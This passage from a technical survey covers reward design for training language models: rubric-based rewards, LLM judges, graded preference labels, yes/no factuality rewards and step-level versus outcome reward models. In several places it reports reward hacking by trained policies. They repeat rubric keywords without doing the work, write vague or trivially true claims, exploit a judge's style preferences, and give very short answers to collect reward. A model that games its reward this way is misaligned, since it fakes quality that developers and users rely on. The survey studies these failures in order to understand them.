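One of these rubrics, for a patient with dangerously acidic blood, shows how such weights can go wrong. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly and recommends all 780 could pass one essential and one important item, for a reward of 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32. An answer that gives only the safe dose passes one essential item and gets 1.0 / 5.3 = 0.19, so the policy would learn to prefer the dangerous answer. Giving zero whenever an essential item fails would not help much,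 because both answers fail one and would get zero.

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, letting the judge decide how to weigh the criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several kinds of reward, including this one, and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers with rubrics written by physicians. The single score based on the whole rubric did best overall, and they describe fixed weights as brittle.

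| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 23.9% |
| Question and reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric, written by physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric added 8.1 points where there was no reference answer and 4.2 where there was one. The gain did not require a powerful model to write the rubrics. Rubrics written by the instruction-trained version of Qwen 7B, which is about the same size as the policy, led to a score of 31.9 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent for rubrics written by GPT-4o. However, HealthBench favours this kind of training because, like the reward, it uses rubrics. The best rubric method beat plain scoring by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only up to 7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice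 science questions.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same rubric for every question, with items such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. This rubric did worse than the question-specific ones, much as irrelevant attributes had failed on images.

Even a specific rubric can become outdated as the policy improves. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises criteria during training. On HealthBench, the method changed 45 per cent of the criteria. In two tests, retraining from scratch with the finished rubric recovered only 5.0 and 20.7 per cent of the method's gains. The best criteria may therefore depend on which mistakes the policy currently makes, although two tests are limited evidence.

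### How many items a rubric needs

Rubrics with more items generally led to slightly higher scores. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, rubrics with only the essential items led to a HealthBench score of 34.9 per cent, and full rubrics led to 37.2 per cent. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8 per cent, so the labels did not help there. An apparently similar set-up scored 35.9 per cent elsewhere in the paper, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

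*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) varied the number of criteria more systematically, on pairs of images. With one criterion per item, a judge with 8 billion parameters picked the image that people preferred in 69.8 per cent of pairs. This rose to 70.2 per cent with five criteria, 72.1 with ten and 74.4 with twenty. Accuracy was still rising at twenty, although the paper's main experiments use five. The test measured how well the judge predicted preferences, not what happens when a policy trains on the criteria. A policy that trains on twenty criteria has twenty chances to find one that it can satisfy superficially. Shan and Shao warn that a policy may repeat a rubric's keywords, for example by writing "I have ensured safety", without doing what the rubric requires.

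Longer rubrics can also help by giving partial credit. If every answer to a question fails a pass/fail check, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. With a rubric, one failed answer may still meet more criteria than another. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) reports that many groups of answers from Qwen2.5-7B got only zeros under a right-or-wrong reward. It also reports that a rubric reward led to better results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

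Adding up points assumes that each passed item is worth its points as evidence of quality. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing to estimate how informative each item is. In its standard form,

probability of passing an item = σ(a × (quality of answer − b))

where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. Take an item with b = 0 and two answers with qualities of 1 and −1. If a is 2, they pass with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the verdict says a lot about quality. If a is 0.2, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and the verdict says almost nothing, however many points the rubric gives it.

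With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO on average across four sets of questions, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard medical and scientific criteria. It assumes that better answers are more likely to pass each item. This may be roughly true of the items for one medical question, but Wu and colleagues' relevance and completeness scores conflicted, so the method would suit them poorly.

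### Judging items separately or together

A judge can apply a rubric in three ways: one item per request, all items in one request with a verdict on each, or all items in one request with a single score. Gunjal and colleagues compared the first and third. The second also gives separate verdicts and takes fewer requests than the first, but each verdict may depend on the other items in the rubric.

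LLM judges often change their verdict on a criterion when they judge others at the same time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts on criteria judged separately and together. With Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, 89 per cent of individual verdicts matched, but all of them matched in only 36 per cent of conversations. Random variation cannot explain this, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98 per cent of the time when they repeated a judgement under the same conditions. In one example, a smaller Qwen3 model scored an answer's factuality 3 out of 5 when judging only that, but 2 when also judging comprehension and readability. The shifts grew with the number of criteria. On scientific questions marked from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's verdicts moved by an average of 0.20 grades with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

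Judging items together can change a judge's verdicts without making them worse. Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts, which the paper used as the standard, 77.3 per cent of the time when it judged items together and 72.9 per cent when it judged them alone. Qwen3-32B agreed less often when it judged items together (81.5 per cent) than when it judged them alone (83.0 per cent). The paper's remedy is to train a judge to give the same verdicts in both conditions. This made Qwen3-8B more consistent but lowered its agreement with GPT-4.1 on joint verdicts to 73.1 per cent.

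Human labels make a better standard. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive 2026 models judge criteria both together and separately, on about 5,000 verdicts from nine sets of human judgements. The two modes were equally accurate to within 5 points in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and seven were inconclusive. Judging together was clearly better in two, both on learners' essays, and clearly worse in two, one of them on long answers to everyday questions. Only the essay gains, of about 6 points each, clearly survived a correction for the number of comparisons.

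Judging items separately took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them together but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the models reason about every item either way. With models of this quality, developers can reasonably choose between the two methods on cost and convenience. A developer with a smaller judge and a long rubric has more reason to test both.

### Weak and strong judges

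Findings differ on which judges benefit most from a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of several sizes choose between a good medical answer and a deliberately damaged version. Rubrics improved every judge's preference accuracy, and the smallest judges gained most. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests whether judges notice planted faults in the work of AI research agents. Rubrics also helped all its judges find faults in final reports, but the largest gain, 33.7 points, went to a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper concludes that a judge has to be capable enough to apply a rubric reliably.

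The kind of rubric may account for the difference. An item such as "recommends about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours" supplies the medical knowledge, so even a small judge can check for a matching statement. The research-agent rubrics consisted of broader dimensions, which leave the judge to work out what counts as a fault. Shan and Shao's survey also suggests that small judges may need more precise criteria than large ones do. It draws on EvoLM, a system that rewrites its own rubrics during training and turned an instruction to ensure mathematical accuracy into "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". The explanation remains a guess, because none of these experiments varied rubric precision and judge size together.

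The choice of judge affects the policy whatever the rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five different judges, and the results varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and discarding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any judge used alone, on both HealthBench and GPQA Diamond. Plain averaging may help so little because it cannot remove errors that all the judges share. On criteria with several grades, Rao and Callison-Burch's judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

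## How many grades a preference label should have

Whoever collects preference labels must decide how many grades each judgement can have, regardless of how many criteria judges assess. Most developers train only on which answer annotators preferred, even when annotators also recorded how much better it was. Studies differ on how much of that detail is worth keeping.

### What a yes/no label leaves out

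Suppose annotators compare the Eiffel Tower answer with two revisions. One corrects the height to 330 metres, and the other only changes "is made of" to "consists of". They might call the first revision much better and the second about equal. If they have to pick a winner each time, they may record both revisions as identical wins. The Bradley–Terry loss then pushes the scores in each pair apart without limit, because it always falls slightly as the difference grows.

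The grade also shows how reliable a label is. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, had annotators grade each preference on four levels. Their reward model for helpfulness picked the preferred answer in 80.7 per cent of held-out pairs graded "significantly better", 67.5 per cent of those graded "better", 60.9 per cent of those graded "slightly better" and 54.7 per cent of those graded "negligibly better" or unsure. Annotators also agreed less on the closer pairs. Close pairs became more common as the policy improved, because annotators more often had to choose between two good answers.

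With yes/no labels, developers can either drop the close pairs, which wastes the work of labeling them, or keep them, which treats a near tie as a clear win. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for Llama 3, Meta merged the top two of four preference grades and discarded pairs given the lower two.

### Putting grades into the loss

Let d be the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. The ordinary loss is −ln σ(d), and researchers have adapted it to graded labels in several ways:

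- Soft targets replace the label 1 with a probability p, so the loss is −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d). An "equal" label has p = 0.5.
- A margin m, larger for stronger preferences, makes the loss −ln σ(d − m). Llama 2 used this method.
- Scaling multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, which has the same effect as repeating strong pairs in the data.

The next table shows how hard each loss pushes the two scores apart, measured by how fast the loss falls as d grows. The settings are examples from *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). "Slightly better" has a probability of 0.75, a margin of 1 and a multiplier of 1, and "significantly better" has a probability of 0.95, a margin of 3 and a multiplier of 3.

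| Loss | Slightly better, d = 1 | Slightly better, d = 3 | Significantly better, d = 1 | Significantly better, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Soft targets | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaling | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

Soft targets are the only one of these methods that limits how far training widens the score difference d. Training raises d until it reaches ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.1 for "slightly better" and 2.9 for "significantly better", and lowers d if it exceeds that value. The reward model can therefore also learn from ties, which move the two scores towards each other.

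Developers can also use the 0-to-4 ratings in the HelpSteer datasets for rating regression, which trains the reward model to predict an answer's rating with a squared-error loss. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, the resulting scores have a fixed meaning, so a developer can, for example, discard every answer that scores below 3.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) compared rating regression with three of the other losses on the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated both answers, then said which was better and by how much. They could not call a tie. The reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B.

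| Labels and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preferences, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Preferences, margin | 91.5% |
| Preferences, scaling | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0% |
| Regression first, then preferences with scaling | 93.7% |

Scaling by the grades added 1.2 points, but using them as margins added nothing. Each method has only one score, so a difference of about a point could be chance. The grades made even less difference when Wang and colleagues trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, each with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points.

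Touvron and colleagues found that adding a margin raised the reward model's accuracy on clearly different pairs, and that a larger margin raised it further but lowered accuracy on similar pairs.

Ratings and preferences seem to contain different information, which may be why combining them worked best. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating on the five-grade scale, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

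All these methods require someone to choose the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues instead let the reward model learn where one grade ends and the next begins. They assume that

probability of grade k or lower = σ(threshold k − d)

where d is now the first answer's score minus the second's. With thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 and a score difference of 1, the model assigns 27 per cent to "better", 35 per cent to "slightly better", 20 per cent to "equal" and the remaining 18 per cent to the two grades below. The loss is −ln of the probability of the grade that the annotator chose, so a label of "slightly better" gives −ln 0.35 = 1.04.

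They trained reward models from three base models on two HelpSteer datasets. Learned thresholds averaged 78.5 per cent on RewardBench across the six combinations, compared with 76.8 for scaling, 75.4 for margins and 73.8 for soft targets. However, learned thresholds scored highest in only three of the six, and the best method changed with the base model.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that learned thresholds cut the number of RewardBench errors from 433 with the ordinary loss to 282, in one of the six combinations. They stress that in the remaining errors the wrong answer was ahead by only 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary loss. This second comparison is unconvincing because their method penalizes large thresholds, which probably keeps the scores small too. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by eight would shrink the wrong answers' lead about as much without correcting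 any errors.

### Why finer labels should help

Soft targets did worst in that comparison, but they have the most developed theory. Liu and colleagues define the true preference for a pair as the share of people who would prefer the first answer, and give each grade a number between 0 and 1. Their one assumption is that the labels for a pair average to its true preference, whatever the scale. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 report that 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds when the ox weighed 1,198.

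Take a pair for which the true preference is 0.8. A randomly chosen person giving a yes/no label will answer 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so the average is right but every single label is wrong by at least 0.2. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, annotators could give 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which also averages 0.8. If they use only the two grades on either side of the true preference t, the variance of a label is

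(upper grade − t) × (t − lower grade)

| Grades | Labels given | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 (80%), 0 (20%) | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 (20%), 0.75 (80%) | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 (100%) | 0 |

The last variance is 0 only because one of the grades equals the true preference. With evenly spaced grades, the largest possible variance is a quarter of the squared gap between neighboring grades, or 0.25 for two grades, 0.06 for three and 0.016 for five. Most of the possible reduction therefore comes from adding a third grade. Averaging independent yes/no labels from three people would also reduce the variance, in this example from 0.16 to 0.053, slightly below that of one three-grade label.

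Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. One scale is a finer version of another if randomly rounding its labels, without changing their average, reproduces the other scale's labels. For example, a label of 0.8 can round to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0.5 with probability 0.4. If a coin toss then rounds each 0.5 to 0 or 1, the total probability of getting 1 is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, the same as with yes/no labels. Any scale that meets the assumption is a finer version of the yes/no scale.

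The theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise. Each of n training pairs gets a random sign ε of +1 or −1, and one looks for the reward model whose losses best match the signs:

complexity = average of [maximum over reward models of (1/n) × sum of ε × loss]

The average covers all possible signs and training sets. A lower complexity gives a tighter limit on how much worse a reward model can do on new pairs than on its training pairs.

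The reason that finer labels cannot raise the complexity takes three steps:

1. The soft-target loss is a straight-line function of the label, so the loss on a fine label equals the average loss over its possible roundings.
2. With fine labels, one reward model has to match the signs on average over all the roundings. With coarse labels, a different reward model can be chosen for each rounding.
3. The maximum of an average is never larger than the average of the maxima, so the complexity with fine labels is at most the complexity with coarse ones.

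Rounding adds noise that a reward model can fit as if it were a pattern. The theorem does not quantify how much finer labels help, and it holds even if the two complexities are equal. With unlimited data, finer labels have no advantage, because every scale that meets the assumption has the same expected loss.

### An experiment with simulated labels

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on about 80,000 pairs of answers. They scored both answers in each pair with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and converted the score difference into a probability, which they treated as the true preference. From this probability they drew labels with two, three or five grades, or they used the probability itself as the label. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, on each kind of label in five separate runs.

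| Labels | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, held-out pairs | Gemma, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grades | 76.7% | 82.4% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 94.0% |

Most of the improvement on RewardBench came from adding a third grade, as the variances would suggest. The third grade added about 3.5 points for each model, well beyond the variation between runs. Going from three grades to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma.

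The results on held-out pairs fit the theory less well. The theorem covers these pairs because they came from the same dataset as the training pairs, but accuracy on them rose by at most half a point. The large gains were on RewardBench, a different set of questions that the theorem doesn't cover. The held-out pairs may have been too easy to leave much room for improvement. The finer labels may also have made the small model imitate the large reward model more closely. The large model ranked first on RewardBench at the time, so closer imitation would be expected to raise the small model's score there.

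### Whether people's grades are right on average

The simulated labels met the assumption by construction, but people's labels may not. Annotators who choose "slightly better" usually mean that the difference is small, whereas under Liu and colleagues' definition the label should mean that about 75 per cent of people would prefer that answer. These meanings differ when a difference is small but obvious. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, so the true preference is close to 1, but annotators may reasonably call the corrected version only slightly better. A soft target of 0.75 would be too low for every such pair, and a yes/no label would be right.

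Finer labels are most useful when data is scarce, because extra data reduces variance but not bias. In the example with a true preference of 0.8, three-grade labels with a bias of b have a mean squared error of 0.06 + b², compared with 0.16 for yes/no labels, so a single three-grade label is better if its bias is below 0.32. If a reward model can average over 100 similar pairs, the errors become 0.0006 + b² and 0.0016, and three-grade labels are better only if their bias is below 0.03.

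Liu and colleagues suggest writing the percentages into the annotators' instructions. This would make clear what each grade means, but annotators would have to estimate what percentage of people would prefer one response over the other. Liu and colleagues did not test whether annotators can do this.

In the available human data, people use grades inconsistently. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and obtained 0.49 for the raw preferences. They raised it to 0.88 by keeping the three most similar labels for each pair, removing pairs where even those three differed widely, and dropping pairs whose average label was near zero. Much of this increase is automatic, because discarding labels that disagree raises agreement. The last step also removed 22 per cent of the pairs, the close ones for which a middle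 grade should be most useful.

Consistent bias may be easier to handle than random disagreement. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade, their method's RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent even when they shifted every label, compared with 84.3 per cent for the original labels. Learned thresholds can move to compensate, unlike fixed soft targets. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones left accuracy at the original level, but replacing more lowered it. Thresholds shared by all annotators would not correct for differences between a cautious annotator and one who exaggerates.

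Agreement among annotators may be a better measure of preference strength than their own ratings of it. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports experiments on MultiPref, a dataset in which annotators marked each preference as slight or clear. Training with these labels raised RewardBench accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). A version that used agreement between annotators needed about 30 per cent fewer pairs to match ordinary training. This fits Liu and colleagues' definition, since agreement directly estimates the share of people who prefer an answer.

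AI judges' scores also depend on the scale they use. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six language models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They rescaled the scores and measured their agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and falls if one set is consistently higher. The average correlation was 0.95 for judging whether text was toxic but only 0.74 for judging open-ended answers. The paper does not report how well two rounds on the same scale agreed, so some of that disagreement may be random.

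Li and colleagues also compared the models' average scores with those of 12 graduate students on 150 items. Agreement was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. They recommend the 0–5 scale, but 0–100 did nearly as well and 0–10 did worst, so agreement did not fall steadily as scales got longer. The best scale also varied by task. On 25 questions that test for common misconceptions, the closest of their tasks to factuality, agreement was 0.57 on 0–5, 0.40 on 0–10 and 0.48 on 0–100. Judges could use fractions on every scale, so the study varied the range of the numbers and not strictly the number of grades available.

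### Preference strength in money

Knowing exactly how many people prefer an answer does not tell a developer how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that yes/no comparisons cannot always identify the best policy. Suppose policy A is better on a medical question and policy B is better on a question about style. Two developers agree on the winner for each question, but one cares more about the medical error and the other cares more about the style. Their comparison data is identical, so any training method must produce the same policy for both, and that policy will be wrong for one of them.

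Grades such as "much better" partly show how strong a preference is, but Whitfill and Slocum object that they are not evenly spaced, so one "much better" is not necessarily worth three of "slightly better". They therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and trained policies to match the amounts. Annotators reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing the better answer.

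In a small test, people gave feedback on three questions and then said which of two policies they preferred overall. Training on the amounts people would pay favoured the policy they preferred in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for training on yes/no choices. In a full training run on a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods matched people's choices about equally often, at 51.6 and 51.1 per cent. The amounts helped more when Whitfill and Slocum used them to weight each pair, giving 56.7 per cent against 52.8. Performance on questions of style fell from 66.7 to 55.6 per cent, as would be expected if training concentrates on larger differences.

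These results support collecting some measure of preference strength, but they don't show that money works better than ordinary grades, which the comparison did not include. The payments were also hypothetical, and people can be careless when no real money is at stake.

### When fewer ties are better

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained reward models on comparisons between short recordings of a simulated robot's movements. A program labeled two recordings as tied if their true rewards differed by less than a threshold. Lower thresholds, which produced fewer ties, led to better policies. At the highest threshold, their method lost its advantage over ordinary comparisons on one task, pressing a button.

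LiRE infers strength of preference from three-way labels (better, equal or worse). It places each new recording in a ranked list by comparing it first with one near the middle, then with one in the upper or lower half, and so on. If the list runs A, B, C from worst to best, C must beat A by more than it beats B, although nobody graded the differences. The lists had about nine levels on average, and each comparison yielded about 11 training pairs. On a box-closing task, with 500 comparisons and the same form of loss, the success rate was 51.5 per cent with lists and 11.3 per cent without.

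A lower threshold means fewer ties, so at a threshold of zero nearly every label would be a plain win or loss. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose middle grade improved accuracy. The difference is probably due to who or what judged the pairs. Choi and colleagues used a program that had access to the true rewards and judged even tiny differences correctly, so calling them ties discarded correct information. People's choices on close pairs are partly random, so a tie may be the more accurate label. LiRE did tolerate some errors, though. On a lever-pulling task, it did better with 30 per cent of its labels wrong than the version without lists did with no wrong labels.

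### The case for a yes/no reward

The reward used to train a policy can also be binary or continuous. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models for factuality without training a reward model. A language model checked each answer against web documents and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction, or 0 otherwise. The researchers compared this binary reward with a continuous one from VeriScore.

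| Model and reward | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| 8B, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| 8B, yes/no | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| 4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| 4B, VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| 4B, yes/no | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

Both rewards made the policies more factual, but the yes/no reward had the larger effect and kept the general quality of answers almost unchanged. In biographies by the 8B model, it cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy trained on VeriScore tended to write vague, trivially true statements or to add correct but irrelevant facts.

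The two rewards differ in more than their number of grades. VeriScore checks each claim for support, whereas the yes/no reward checks the whole answer for contradictions. Chen and colleagues therefore tried versions in between. Converting VeriScore to a yes/no reward with a threshold of 0.5 still lowered the quality of answers, so having two grades was not enough. Counting contradictions among single claims also failed, because the policy wrote less relevant statements. The version that came closest to testing the number of grades alone kept the whole-answer check but had the same language model give a rating from 0 to 10, and the policy learned to exploit the model's style preferences.

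The training algorithm may make this worse. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71, their rewards become −1, 1, −1 and 1, the same as if two had failed and two had passed. A judge's slight preference for one style can therefore count as much as a real error. With a yes/no reward, four answers that all pass get the same score, so their style makes no difference. But answers that all fail also get the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them either.

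None of this contradicts the theory for preference labels. Liu and colleagues' theorem is about learning a reward model from noisy labels, whereas Chen and colleagues trained a policy against a fixed judge, whose weaknesses the policy could learn to exploit. A developer could train a reward model on graded labels and then convert its scores to pass or fail before training the policy on them, although neither group tested that combination.

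A yes/no reward has a weakness too, because it passes answers that admit ignorance. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained 8B policy declined to answer 55 per cent of the time, and the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 22 to 40 per cent. Declining to answer is useful up to a point, but when Chen and colleagues set the drift penalty too low, the policy earned its reward by writing very short answers that contained little information.

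## Scoring each reasoning step or only the final result

Much of the research on coarse and fine feedback concerns mathematics, where software can check a final answer with little effort. Developers can therefore get a coarse label for every solution a language model writes. Labels for the individual steps take far more effort to produce, and studies differ on how much they help.

### A sum with one wrong step

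A shop sells pens in packs of three for £2 and takes £1 off every order. Asked what 12 pens cost, a language model writes:

1. 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs
2. 4 × £2 = £9
3. £9 − £1 = £8

The correct answer is £7. An outcome reward model learns from one label for the whole solution, here 0. A process reward model learns from a label for each step: 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The third step's label is debatable, because the subtraction is right but starts from a wrong number. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used labels only up to the first mistake.

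Step labels and outcome labels are easy to compare when labeling stops at the first mistake, because the step labels then add only that mistake's position. In a ten-step solution, the first mistake can be in any of the ten steps or there can be none, which makes eleven possible results. Step labels can therefore supply up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits of information, and an outcome label at most 1 bit.

A solution with bad reasoning can also get a positive outcome label. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, so he uses 12 masks in two days. A language model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled that to 12. Because the final answer is right, the solution's outcome label is 1.

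Lightman and colleagues compare whole solutions by multiplying each solution's step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. Scores of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.6 for the pen problem give 0.057. Multiplying slightly favours short solutions, because ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but it made almost no difference to their results.

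### Three ways to label steps

People can label the steps. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a correct reference solution and asked them to find the first step that was false or that had to be undone to reach the right answer. Annotators often disagreed. In one set of solutions with correct answers, both annotators found a wrong step in 0.5 per cent, and at least one did in 6.5 per cent. Instructions can also lead annotators to label correct steps as wrong. Lightman and colleagues told annotators to mark a step negative if it contained a computation that was hard to verify, even if the computation was right. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, uses the same rule.

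The second method needs only the correct final answer. A language model completes the solution several times from the end of each step, and the step counts as correct if enough completions reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight completions and required only one to succeed.

This tests whether completions can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. In the pen sum, a completion might correct 4 × 2 to 8 and finish with £7, and step 2 would then count as correct. Hard problems cause the opposite error. If a completion from a correct step succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, all eight fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, and the correct step gets a 0. If completions recover from a wrong step 10 per cent of the time, that step gets a 1 with probability 0.57.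 Requiring more successes for a 1 mislabels fewer wrong steps but more correct ones. As Zhang and colleagues raised the requirement, their reward models got steadily worse.

A language model can also judge the steps directly, but it may overlook mistakes. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, report that a judge given the correct answer tends to pass flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and to fail sound ones when it is wrong. They instead had the judge check each solution 16 times without the answer and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89 per cent of 788 steps, compared with 76 per cent for a single check. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but not those the judge makes every time.

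Formal mathematics allows stricter checking of each step. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from the proof checker Lean to train a reward model for proofs written in ordinary language.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a wrong step. They trained one version of the model on its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and another to imitate solutions written by people, which is a form of feedback on the process. They sampled 96 solutions per problem from each version and used either a majority vote or a reward model to help choose one.

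| The language model learned from | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two versions had similar rates of final-answer errors, but the one that learned from right answers made reasoning errors much more often. The last two rows compare outcome and process reward models, which hardly differed, though the first result is often taken as that comparison. Their reasoning error rates of 4.4 and 3.5 per cent amount to about nine and seven of the 200 solutions that annotators checked.

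The process reward model was unlikely to differ much from the outcome reward model. It was trained on 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, whereas the outcome reward model could use 96 automatically labelled solutions for each of about 7,100 problems. Uesato and colleagues also initialized the process reward model from the trained outcome reward model, so it benefited from the outcome labels too.

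The outcome reward model had also learned something close to step checking. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the final answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

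Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 step labels, about 80 times as many, on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH, a much harder dataset. Their models started from GPT-4. They mostly gave annotators solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model, because each contained a mistake that the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions selected in a similar way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

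"Let's Verify Step by Step" used its reward models only to pick the best of many solutions, not to train a policy. With 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it picked a correct one for 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

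These two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large process reward model labelled the same solutions twice, once by step and once as a whole. Training on step labels led to better choices at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large model also worked better than labels from checking the final answer, probably because that check passes solutions that are right by luck. But a model's labels may be easier to imitate than people's, so human step labels could have a smaller advantage.

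Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the earlier study by Uesato and colleagues to the number of labels. The earlier study had compared a little process supervision with a lot of outcome supervision, and in Lightman and colleagues' experiment the two did about equally well. The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too.

### When outcome labels are enough

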